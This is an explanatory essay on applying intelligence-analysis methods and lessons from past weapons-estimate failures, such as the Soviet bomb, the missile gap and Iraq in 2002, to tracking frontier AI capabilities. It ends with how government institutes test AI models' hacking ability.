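# Applying intelligence analysis methods to tracking frontier AI capabilities

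## What technical intelligence is and how tracking AI resembles it

Technical intelligence is the assessment of foreign weapons, science and technology from secret and open evidence. Analysts estimate how far a rival's missile can fly, or how soon a country could build a nuclear weapon, usually without examining the technology itself. Governments now ask similar questions about artificial intelligence. They want to know what the most capable systems can do, what next year's will do, and how much developers are keeping secret.

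*An Inflection Point for Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (Holmes and Greenlee, 2018) compares several definitions of the field. US military doctrine ties it mainly to weapon systems, including their capabilities, their weaknesses and the research behind them. A US interagency committee that dates from 1949 used a broader definition, covering "scientific potential, activity, and intent". R. V. Jones, the British government scientist often called the father of the field, wrote of a "constant vigil for new applications of science to warfare by the enemy". Holmes and Greenlee favour the broad definition, and tracking AI requires it, because an AI model is not a weapon system, even though people can use one to design weapons or break into computers.

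Technical intelligence and AI tracking have begun to connect in Washington. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House task force on AI. But in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, Gold (2026) describes the task force as using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, which is different from estimating what their systems can do. A bill from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), comes closer to that. It has a section on "proliferation assessments", a term familiar from nuclear weapons control, for exports of AI-related technologies.

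### From a question to an estimate

In the textbook version of intelligence work, a policymaker with a decision to make asks a question, and managers turn it into instructions for collectors. The collectors gather satellite pictures, intercepted messages, reports from human sources and foreign publications. Specialists process this material into usable form, such as a translation or a description of a photograph. Analysts then combine the results into a written answer, which goes back to "the same policymaker who started the cycle", as the CIA puts it in a plain-language briefing.

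Suppose a defence secretary asks whether a rival's new missile could destroy underground silos. An analyst breaks the question into parts that evidence can address, such as range, accuracy and warhead size. The analyst sorts the existing reports under each part, asks collectors for whatever is missing, and writes a judgment, giving the reasons for it and the gaps in the evidence. The job calls for technical training. In its recruitment notice *Science Technology & Weapons Analyst* (2024), the CIA lists degrees from aerospace engineering to computer science and expects analysts to "drive intelligence collection efforts" as well as read the results.

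Gregory Treverton and Bryan Gabbard interviewed three dozen leaders and analysts for the research organisation RAND in 2003 and 2004, and concluded that the textbook intelligence cycle no longer existed, if it ever had. Raw reports often go straight to policymakers. Most analysts spend their days on current, tactical questions and have little time to understand anything in depth.

The most formal intelligence product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a judgment on one question, agreed among the US intelligence agencies, with dissents recorded. Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) describes how one is produced. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts under the director of national intelligence, first circulates "terms of reference". According to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, these set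 the key questions, drafting duties and timetable. In the early decades, officials included questions even if no one could yet answer them, partly so that collectors would know what to look for. One or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials from all the agencies argue over it. The agency heads and the director then consider the result before it goes to the president, senior policymakers and two congressional committees.

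Readers of intelligence have little time. Nye (1996), in *Testimony of Joseph Nye*, recalled trying to find five minutes in the morning to read a two-page summary while running a policy office at the Pentagon. He had earlier chaired the National Intelligence Council, so he had experience both producing and using intelligence. For longer-range questions, his office scheduled a meeting of half an hour or an hour with the analysts and questioned them closely in person.

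A 2004 review by senior intelligence officials, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, found that intelligence estimates seldom contained new analysis and mostly compiled earlier judgments. The Service thinks estimates are most valuable where the evidence is sensitive or outsiders know little, and that on broad themes they may be no better than the work of leading academics. If the same applies to AI, an estimate of what one company is running privately could be valuable, and an official essay on the future of AI would probably be less so.

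Intelligence analysts call their working methods and standards analytic tradecraft. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, traces them to Cold War figures such as Sherman Kent and Richards Heuer, who assumed that analysts are as prone to bias as anyone else. The standards therefore require analysts to show their work and report contrary evidence. Kent also held that even careful analysis is useless if it arrives too late for the decision.

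### Capability and intention, secrets and mysteries

Capability is what an actor could do with the means it has or could soon have, and intention is what it plans to do with them. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) assigns the two to different analysts. In *Analysis*, DIA's guide for applicants, scientific and technical analysts study foreign capabilities in research and engineering, while strategic and regional analysts assess "foreign national goals and intentions".

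Capability and intention do not always match. A 2007 estimate on Iran judged that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 but was at least keeping the option open. Intention is also easy to misread. CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* recounts that in September 1962 the US agencies argued against the prospect of Soviet offensive missiles in Cuba.

A typical capability question about AI is whether a model can find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write the code to exploit it. The relevant intentions are those of the developer, who decides what to train the model for and whether to release it, and of the users, who decide whether to repair the flaw or use it in an attack.

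A separate distinction is between secrets and mysteries. Nye describes secrets as things one can steal, such as the size of the warhead on the SS-20, a Soviet nuclear missile. Mysteries are questions that theft cannot answer, because the people one would steal from do not know the answer either. His example was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in Russia a year later.

Weapons programs also involve mysteries. Nye supposed that Iran, relying on its own resources, would need about ten years to make a nuclear weapon. But the Soviet Union had just collapsed, and black markets might suddenly supply nuclear material and experts. The date of Iran's first bomb could not be found in any Iranian file because it depended on deals that nobody had made yet.

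RAND uses "puzzle" for roughly what Nye calls a secret, and counts the number and accuracy of Soviet missiles among the puzzles that Cold War analysts solved. It adds that some questions are hard to answer because the answer depends partly on what one's own side does. Soviet weapons programmes mostly went ahead whatever Washington did, whereas terrorists adapt to the defences they meet. AI developers probably fall somewhere between the two, since they respond to rivals' releases, regulation and limits on chip sales. A forecast that prompts a new policy may therefore change the outcome it predicted.

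In AI, an unreleased model's results on its developer's own tests are a secret, because someone at the company can look them up. Whether a model whose training has not begun will be able to carry out a month of programming work is a mystery. The chief executive may have a confident opinion but does not know, and a spy could obtain only plans and internal forecasts.

AI also produces a case in between. Soviet engineers knew the size of the SS-20's warhead because they chose it. AI developers train a model and then test it to find out what it can do, because they don't choose its abilities one by one. An existing model may therefore have an ability that nobody, including its developer, has noticed yet, and an experiment might reveal that ability when stolen documents would not.

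### How people follow AI progress now

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability at the time, whether released or not. An internal model is one that a developer has trained, and may be using, but has not released. The strongest frontier model at a given time may well be internal, because developers test and use their systems before they sell them.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics problems or software repairs, with a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores or by the votes of people comparing two models' answers to the same request. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, which means the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to get a model's best performance. A model that must write a program in one attempt, without running it, will usually do worse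 than the same model with a working computer and several attempts. A score therefore reflects both the model and the test set-up, and a low score may be due to the set-up.

Most people who follow AI rely on published scores and expert impressions. A company announces a model with a table of results, the leaderboards change, and researchers who have used the model for a few days post their opinions. Following these sources is quick and takes little effort, and much of the information is useful. But they seldom give a probability or list the observations that would change the writer's mind, and they cover internal models only as far as developers disclose information about them. Benchmarks also have their own flaws. An intelligence analyst would weigh scores and expert opinions alongside other evidence.

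Nye thought that official analysts should ask what they add to CNN and *The Economist*. Anyone who proposes to apply their methods to AI should likewise be able to say what those methods add to a leaderboard and a few well-informed blogs.

### Where the likeness holds

Technical intelligence and AI tracking both deal with hidden programmes. Cold War analysts could see deployed missiles from above, but not the next design in the workshop. Similarly, outside observers of AI can use a developer's current product, but not its successor, which runs only on the developer's machines. Some companies deliberately hold back their strongest systems. CyberScoop, a news outlet, mentions their efforts to withhold or restrict advanced models in its report on a joint warning from cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

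Both also depend on sources with something to gain. The National Academies' *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022) warns that some foreign contacts may be too willing to work with US agencies because they hope to distort what the agencies learn. AI companies have milder, conflicting motives. A company may want to seem ahead of its rivals to investors but unremarkable to regulators. Assessors have interests too. The Congressional Research Service notes that agency perspectives can colour an estimate when its conclusions affect the shape of US forces. Similarly, a research group's interests may colour its assessments if its funding depends on AI seeming dangerous or safe.

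Surprise is also harmful in both fields because countermeasures take time. In a recruitment brochure, DIA (2024), a DIA engineer describes studying foreign weapons partly so that American designers know how to defeat them. People who defend computer networks similarly need time to repair their software before attackers get a model that can find its vulnerabilities. Surprise can disrupt more ordinary planning too. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that a small federal office could have foreseen AI's electricity shortage years earlier by extrapolating trends in computing power. False alarms also do harm. In late 1990 US intelligence predicted at least six months of fighting and many casualties in the Gulf, and several senators voted against a war whose ground phase ended within days.

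### Where it breaks down

Private firms build frontier models. This makes tracking easier for most analysts, because firms advertise, publish research and sell access, and a government can question them or pass a law, but it may make tracking harder for American intelligence agencies. The U.S. Intelligence Community's (2026) annual threat assessment describes the United States as the leader in AI and China as the most capable competitor. But National Intelligence Estimates cover foreign matters, and the National Academies list legal limits on the agencies' undisclosed participation in US organisations. The agencies' secret methods are therefore least useful for tracking the most important AI companies.

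The largest advantage AI analysts have over missile analysts is that anyone can test a released model. A tester can put a model through thousands of tasks, change one condition and run them all again, which no missile analyst could do with a Soviet weapon. Analysts can also learn a lot from open evidence. According to CyberScoop, the Five Eyes statement does not specifically cite secret sources, and much of its reasoning matches what outside experts had been saying for months. Nye guessed that the secret share of the evidence might be 90 percent for a question about North Korea and 10 percent for one about the environment. For released models the share is close to the environmental figure, while for internal models it is much closer to the North Korean one.

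The speed of AI development makes it harder to track. The Five Eyes agencies wrote of AI's effect on hacking and cyber defence that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Getting all the US intelligence agencies to agree on an estimate can take a long time, and when they rushed one on Iraq's weapons in four weeks in 2002, parts of it were badly wrong. The threat assessment of March 2026 looks mainly one year ahead, which suits a missile programme, but several new AI models may appear before the next edition. One advantage of short-range forecasts is that an analyst tracking AI can learn within a year or two how good they were.

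AI is also general-purpose, which may be the hardest difference to handle. A few numbers describe most of what matters about a missile. In its assessment of AI, the U.S. Intelligence Community lists effects on targeting, weapons design, cyber operations and uncrewed vehicles in the defence industry alone, and it expects AI's impact on all industries to grow. In the same assessment's section on weapons of mass destruction, it says that dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, make a programme's emergence and progress harder to detect. This problem is acute for AI, because a large order of chips shows that someone means to train or run big models but reveals almost nothing about which of the resulting abilities the buyer wants.

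### The example question

The later sections all address whether, by 31 December 2027, any developer will have a model that completes at least half of a set of month-long software projects without human help.

"Month-long" refers to the time a skilled person would need, regardless of how fast the model works. "Any developer" includes Chinese companies as well as American ones. "Have" covers internal models, so the answer could become yes without the public noticing.

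In December 2026 the question is part secret and part mystery. The secret is whether some company already has such a model, which its staff may know or could find out with the right tests. Nobody knows whether training runs in 2027 will produce one, and that is the mystery. The question is about capability, but the answer also depends on intention, because a developer has to think long software projects are worth the computing power.

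The wording also doesn't specify which projects to use, what counts as finished or how much elicitation to allow. Two analysts could agree on every fact about a model and still give opposite answers if one allowed it a single attempt at each project and the other allowed ten.

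## Failures in assessing foreign weapons programmes

US and British intelligence agencies have badly misjudged several foreign weapons programmes. Governments have since released many of the estimates, so readers can compare what analysts knew and wrote with what the other country was doing. Analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before 1991 and the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme, and did not foresee India's 1998 nuclear tests. They also greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles around 1960, and in 2002 they judged that Iraq had weapons it did not have.

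### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Steury (2005) traces the earlier forecasts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. In October 1946 ORE expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 it thought a bomb before 1953 doubtful, and one before 1951 almost impossible. By July 1948, after nearly two years of further work, it had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the most probable, a forecast that was more precise than the one from 1946 but less accurate.

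In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman that a Soviet bomb was only "remotely possible" by mid-1950 and that the most probable date was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one ten months before the first date and almost four years before the second. According to Burr (2009), Hillenkoetter later told a congressional committee that the error was only "a few months". That is roughly true if measured from mid-1950, but the committee's chairman then read out the words about mid-1953.

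ORE had little direct evidence. Soviet physicists no longer published on atomic energy, and the interior ministry ran the weapons sites. The analysts therefore worked from the programme's inputs, above all uranium. The United States had almost all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50 percent uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2 percent. Western governments also bought up foreign ore and restricted exports of equipment. ORE concluded that scarcity would slow the Soviet project, and it used the American wartime project to judge how long the remaining steps would take.

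Better evidence came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. An engineer reported in December 1946 that the plant was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to separate uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. An American analyst recalled in a CIA article that the analysts looked for an innocent explanation by asking which ordinary German industries used calcium, and how much. Steury says there was none for such quantities. A source at the plant supplied papers showing rail cars bound for a uranium works near Moscow, and wartime aerial photographs supported his production figures. From the amount of calcium, analysts calculated that the Soviets could be making 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

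In June 1947, ORE's analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, but they dismissed the evidence because they judged that the Soviets had too little uranium to run them. Their figures for Soviet reserves came from prewar geological surveys, which the calcium should have made them doubt. Soviet miners were already digging usable ore in the Urals.

Analysts had another chance to correct the forecast in 1948, when Hillenkoetter told Truman in a memorandum that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. The agency raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviet Union might have by 1955 but did not change its forecast date for the first one. If scarce uranium was a main reason to expect a late bomb, the higher uranium estimate should have brought that date forward too.

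By July 1949 a joint committee of several agencies had proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors need to run, while others use very pure graphite. In a covering note, published among the papers of the State Department (1949), the official Gordon Arneson wrote that a programme using only heavy water could not produce a bomb before mid-1951. He added that there were "not even low grade rumors" of suitable Soviet graphite, though he did not rule it out. He also wrote that the committee had tried to be cautious by assuming that Soviet scientists would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. The estimate was still too late because its starting assumptions were wrong. The Soviets had built a graphite reactor, and its plutonium went into the bomb they tested eight weeks after the note.

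The American timetable left out several Soviet advantages: captured German scientists, information published after the war, spies inside the American project, and the knowledge that a bomb would work. Burr writes that spying saved the Soviets a year or two, which would account for at most about half of the error. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR*, written in October 1949, credited the test to the "top priority" Moscow had given the project. Forecasts of Chinese AI that start from a shortage of chips could go wrong in the same way, as DeepSeek's release of a strong model in January 2025 reminded many American observers.

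### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review that Howard Stoertz wrote in 1968, identifies the December 1957 estimate as the worst. In it, analysts wrote that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

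American analysts understood the Soviet missile itself fairly well. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints a classified history by two CIA analysts, which describes a review of the evidence by a panel of outside engineers in 1959. The panel used radar tracking, intercepted signals and photographs of the test range. It correctly estimated the weight of the missile and its 6,000-pound warhead, but put the thrust at 750,000 pounds when the true figure was a million. The panel had expected 20 to 30 test launches between November 1958 and the following July, but there had been only 15 by late August, so it dropped the idea that Moscow was running a crash programme.

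Evidence of missiles ready for use was scarce. In 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It could confirm only one, the test range, and rated four others as possible and none as probable. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, had asked American contractors what it took to install missiles. From their answers he calculated that 500 missiles might require as many as 500,000 construction workers. An effort of that size should have left traces, and he could not explain why the agencies had found so few. The Air Force said the agencies were looking in the wrong places.

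Analysts still gave figures for Soviet missile deployment. In an unpublished note of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the estimates office, wrote that the evidence was so poor that his staff would have preferred not to, but he thought the missile was too important for them to have "the option". Stoertz found that the analysts had also reasoned that a lack of firm evidence did not mean a lack of missiles. That was true, but it left them only Soviet factory capacity and assumed Soviet goals to estimate from.

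The table shows what they projected, using figures from Bird and Bird and the September 1961 estimate in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Soviet ICBM launchers at | Main estimate, Feb 1960 | Air Force dissent, Feb 1960 | Main estimate, June 1961 | Main estimate, Sept 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | | | 4 |
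| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (as of September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

The analysts' central mistake was assuming that Moscow would widely deploy any missile it kept testing. The first Soviet ICBM flew reliably, but it was huge, and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long. Around 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller successor. Analysts took the continued tests as the best sign of coming deployment, but the tests were also consistent with that decision. An AI developer could likewise train a very capable model, find it too expensive to run widely and put its effort into the next one.

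Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. He declared in February 1959 that Soviet factories were mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA papers that year accepted it as fact.

In June 1961 the Army and Navy correctly put the current Soviet force at "a few", while the Air Force said at least 120. But nobody had much evidence, and Bird and Bird point out that the highest figures came from the service with the most to gain from a large Soviet threat. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so their low figure may owe as much to self-interest as to better analysis.

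### How satellites corrected the estimate

The first successful American photographic satellite flew in August 1960 and returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by the U-2 spy plane over the country. Its pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but they gave analysts the far wider coverage they had lacked. To show that a large missile force did not exist, analysts had to look almost everywhere it might be.

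In 1961 analysts described launch complexes with eight launchers each, so a force of 160 launchers would need 20 complexes. If these were placed at random across the likely territory and analysts recognised every site they photographed, photographs covering a tenth of the territory would have about a 12 percent chance of missing all 20 (0.9 to the power of 20). Photographs covering half would have about a one-in-a-million chance. Finding nothing is therefore moderately good evidence against a large force at one-tenth coverage and overwhelming evidence at half coverage. An analyst who initially gave the large force a 50 percent chance should have lowered that to about 11 percent even at one-tenth coverage.

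By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas. They had also learned what to look for, because the launch sites in the field closely resembled installations at the test range. Several places they had long suspected were empty. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, had reported that spring that Khrushchev's missile force was largely a bluff. His report alone had not been enough to settle the question, but it agreed with the photographs.

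In about three months, the analysts cut their estimate of current launchers from 50–100 to 10–25, which was still somewhat too high. Their forecast of 75–125 launchers for mid-1963, however, included the true number, 91. To make that forecast, they explained why the current force was small and then estimated how long the new sites would take to finish. The Air Force dissented again and forecast about 250.

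The same photographs confirmed another estimate. In June analysts had judged that the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. In September they kept almost the same number, with more confidence. That estimate has received much less attention than the missile gap.

Even with satellite photographs, analysts still made forecasting errors. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that projections in the 1960s failed to allow for the sacrifices Soviet leaders would make to match or exceed American missile numbers. Photographs could show sites under construction but not decisions that Moscow had yet to make. The low projections later helped lead to the creation of Team B, a group of outside critics who challenged the CIA's estimates in 1976.

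### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards began a much larger programme to make them. Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines, ran much of the programme.

Western agencies had some evidence. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American analysts correctly suspected an accident at a military laboratory there. During the 1980s the US government publicly accused Moscow of breaking the treaty. The agencies' judgment that a programme existed was therefore sound, but they concentrated on military sites and had little idea of the civilian network or its size.

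Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a network of institutes and factories doing weapons work under civilian cover, including research on antibiotic-resistant plague. His British questioners learned something about intention as well as capability from the plague research, because plague spreads from person to person. An army would hesitate to use it near its own troops, so its likelier targets were distant cities. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and put the organisation's staff at around 30,000.

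Part of the difficulty was that weapons plants and vaccine plants use much of the same equipment, so analysts could not tell them apart in satellite photographs. American experience probably contributed too. President Nixon had ended the US programme in 1969, when many officials thought biological weapons had little military use, and it was easy to assume that Soviet planners agreed. The Soviets made the same mistake about the United States. Alibek recalled believing that it must have a secret programme of its own, until he visited former American facilities in 1991 and found none.

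Biopreparat may be the most similar of these cases to AI. The same staff and equipment served both medicine and weapons, and outsiders learned the scale of the weapons work only when an insider told them. Similarly, a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is being run to answer customers' questions or to train a secret model.

### India's nuclear tests in 1998

India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and nobody doubted that it could do so again, so analysts in 1998 had to judge whether its new government would. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) took office in March of that year at the head of a coalition, having promised in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a briefing for Congress, sets out the evidence that a test was unlikely. Indian leaders told American officials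 that they were reviewing the country's whole security policy and planned nothing hasty, and the new prime minister had a reputation as a moderate.

Recent history also seemed to suggest that India would not test. In late 1995 American satellites had spotted preparations at India's test site, although the pictures were "as clear as mud", according to declassified documents quoted in Burr (2013). Washington protested and India did not test. Richelson thinks this may have helped persuade analysts that India would hold back again (*U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, 2006). A CIA paper of 13 April 1998 barely discussed the nuclear question and suggested that a change of policy was not imminent. India carried out tests on 11 and 13 May. The director of central intelligence said, "We did not get it right. Period" (Tenet, 1998, *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George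 J. Tenet*).

After US intelligence failed to predict India's nuclear tests in May 1998, CIA director George Tenet gave David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, ten days to find out why. Jeremiah described a "mindset that said everybody else is going to work like we work" at a news conference, according to a transcript held by the Federation of American Scientists. American analysts expected politicians to drop a campaign promise once they saw the problems of office. They also asked why India would sacrifice economic benefits by testing. But the governing BJP had good reason to hurry, because its previous government had lasted only 13 days and it now led a coalition of 14 parties.

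Collection was also weak. The agencies checked the test site regularly but not constantly, and India took care to hide its preparations from satellites. The American protest in 1995 may have shown Indian officials what the satellites could see. Jeremiah added that the agencies collected many more pictures than their staff could examine.

Jeremiah's recommendations included wider use of outside experts. That might help, but outsiders who share the analysts' assumptions will not correct them. Best quotes one respected scholar who wrote after the election that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States "by going openly nuclear". Jeremiah's proposal to bring in people who would argue for contrary hypotheses seems more promising.

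An inquiry after the 1974 test had also blamed low priority and poor communication between agencies. It criticised an earlier estimate for "waffling judgments", a phrase quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*. Richelson calls the explanations for 1974 and 1998 "strikingly similar", so correctly identifying the problems after the first failure evidently did not prevent the second.

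### Iraq before 1991 and in 2002

Before the Gulf War of 1991, US analysts knew that Iraq wanted a nuclear weapon but generally thought it was several years from having one. After the war, United Nations inspectors found a much larger programme than analysts had described. Part of it used calutrons, machines that separate the explosive form of uranium with powerful magnets. The United States had used them in the Second World War and abandoned them as inefficient, and Western analysts had not expected another country to choose them. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries taking the equipment away. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq also admitted to a crash effort in 1990 to make one bomb from reactor fuel.

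American analysts concluded that they had been too trusting and that Iraq was good at hiding weapons. The lesson was reasonable, but it influenced how they read all later evidence. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and little new evidence came in afterwards. In a hurried National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002, the US intelligence agencies wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Most of them thought Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade.

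Much of the case that Iraq was pursuing nuclear weapons rested on its attempt to buy up to 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes' walls were too thick for centrifuges and that the tubes were better suited to artillery rockets. Iraq already made a rocket using tubes of the same size. The State Department's analysts sided with the specialists and recorded a dissent, but the majority kept the centrifuge explanation, even though the tubes were actually for rockets.

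The biological case depended heavily on an Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who said Iraq had built mobile laboratories for making biological agents. German intelligence questioned him and passed on nearly a hundred reports, but did not let the CIA interview him before the war. A report from one of the other sources who seemed to support him stayed in use even though the Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified that source as a fabricator. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made up his story.

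Pasechnik was also a single source at first, but his account had support that Curveball's did not. British officials could question him in person over a long period, his account fitted the earlier evidence from Sverdlovsk, and visits to Biopreparat sites in 1991 and Alibek's testimony later corroborated it.

After the invasion of March 2003, an American-led search team found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. The WMD Commission, a panel appointed by President George W. Bush, reported in March 2005 that the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons. RAND quotes the Commission's finding that analysts were "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions", and the Senate Intelligence Committee's finding that most of the major judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying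 intelligence reporting".

The Commission also traced the later error to the earlier one. Analysts who had missed a hidden programme before 1991 began to assume that one existed, and they wanted proof that it did not. When searches found nothing, they took this as a sign of successful concealment, so no likely observation could have changed their minds. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and by March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency was reporting no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The agencies did not revise the Iraq estimate before the invasion, whereas in 1961 analysts had used new coverage to cut their figures within months.

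The Commission also found that analysts thought they saw more activity at suspected chemical weapons sites in 2002, but that satellites had begun photographing those sites more often. Some of the apparent increase was probably due to the extra photographs. Similarly, a rise in reports of AI models doing alarming things could be partly due to more people testing for such behaviour.

Saddam's behaviour helped mislead the agencies. After his capture, he told American interrogators that he had wanted Iran to remain unsure about his weapons. Officials in Washington had reasoned that a ruler with nothing to hide would let inspectors prove it, and had given too little thought to what Saddam wanted Iran to believe.

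### Why famous failures mislead

Official inquiries usually follow disasters, so the best-documented estimates are mostly the bad ones, which makes it hard to learn causes from them. Suppose analysts write 100 estimates and 20 turn out wrong. An inquiry into the 20 finds that 18 of them relied on an old, untested assumption, and it blames the assumption. But if 72 of the 80 correct estimates also relied on one, the share is 90 percent in both groups, and the habit does not help to distinguish good estimates from bad. Scoring large numbers of ordinary estimates is a better test than studying only the failures, because it shows how common the habit is among correct estimates.

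Some successful warnings also leave no event to investigate. In 1995 US intelligence agencies noticed India preparing for a nuclear test, the US government protested, and the test did not take place. A researcher who listed Indian tests and checked for earlier warnings would miss this case, and one who listed warnings and checked for later tests might count it as a false alarm.

The United States failed to predict when the Soviet Union would first test a nuclear bomb, but it did detect the test in 1949. In 1947 General Eisenhower had ordered the Air Force to build a system for detecting foreign nuclear explosions. On 3 September 1949 one of its aircraft, flying from Japan to Alaska, picked up radioactive dust on its filters. The system had given 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes such as earthquakes. Scientists confirmed that the dust came from a plutonium bomb and dated the explosion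 to within a few days. Soviet leaders had hoped to keep the test secret and were probably stunned when Truman announced it on 23 September. Yet according to Burr, ORE produced a paper on 20 September, after the Air Force had detected the dust, repeating that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953.

Historians sometimes disagree about what counts as a failure. A summary of research by David (2020) lists the first Soviet ICBM tests and Sputnik among the breakthroughs that the United States missed. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, argue that intelligence officers had warned of a satellite and that it was mainly the public who were shocked. Bird and Bird's chronology partly supports Ryan and Keeley on the missile, since a U-2 photographed the launch site three weeks before Moscow announced its test. People who never read a warning, or did not believe it,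 may later blame analysts for failing to give one.

Hindsight also makes the BJP's manifesto look like an obvious clue, but parties everywhere publish promises they do not keep, and an analyst who believed them all would raise many false alarms. The inquiries help show how particular mistakes happened, but they are much weaker evidence of how often analysts make them or which remedies work.

### Causes of failure

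Most of the cases had several causes, and some causes pushed estimates in opposite directions. The last column of the table shows the form each cause might take in AI.

| Cause | Where it contributed | Possible form in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror-imaging: assuming that others think and work as we do | ORE timed the Soviet bomb by the American project. Analysts in 1998 expected India to weigh the costs of testing as Washington would. | Assuming that every developer must follow the leading company's methods and budget |
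| Inherited assumptions: keeping an old belief without testing it again | Prewar uranium surveys outweighed the Bitterfeld calcium. After 1991 analysts took hidden Iraqi weapons for granted. | Relying on last year's view of what models cannot do |
| Single sources: resting a judgment on one person or report | Curveball supplied most of the evidence for Iraq's mobile laboratories. | Trusting one leak, or one company's tests of its own model |
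| Absence of evidence read as evidence: drawing conclusions from silence without asking what a search would have found | In 1949 a lack of reports about graphite favoured a later date. In 2002 a lack of weapons suggested concealment. | Treating a company's silence as proof that it has no stronger internal model, or that it is hiding one |
| Worst-case projection: treating the most a rival could do as what it will do | The 1957 estimate allowed for 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 at the latest. There were four launchers. | Assuming that a developer will put every chip it owns into one training run |

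## Where evidence about AI capabilities comes from and how to grade it

Outsiders have several kinds of evidence about what AI models can do, and most of it reaches them through someone with a stake in the answer. The table is a rough guide, and the delays vary by developer.

| Source | Best evidence of | When it usually arrives | Who could distort or withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and independent tests | Performance on set tasks | Days to months after testers get access | Developers, by limiting access; governments, by classifying results |
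| System cards | The developer's own test results | On release day; often never for internal models | The developer |
| Chips, power and satellite images | How much computing a developer could use | Often a year or more before the resulting model | Smugglers, and firms that exaggerate their building plans |
| Papers and hiring | Research directions | Months after the work for papers, before it for job notices | Developers that stop publishing |
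| Usage and incident records | What people do with models | Weeks to months after the event | Model providers, victims and attackers |
| Insiders' statements | Internal models and plans | At any time | The insider, and whoever passes the statement on |

### Tests and system cards

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a typical government test. The developer Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The institute has tested models' hacking ability since 2023 and has had to keep making its tests harder. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines, it must find and carry out a whole attack by itself.

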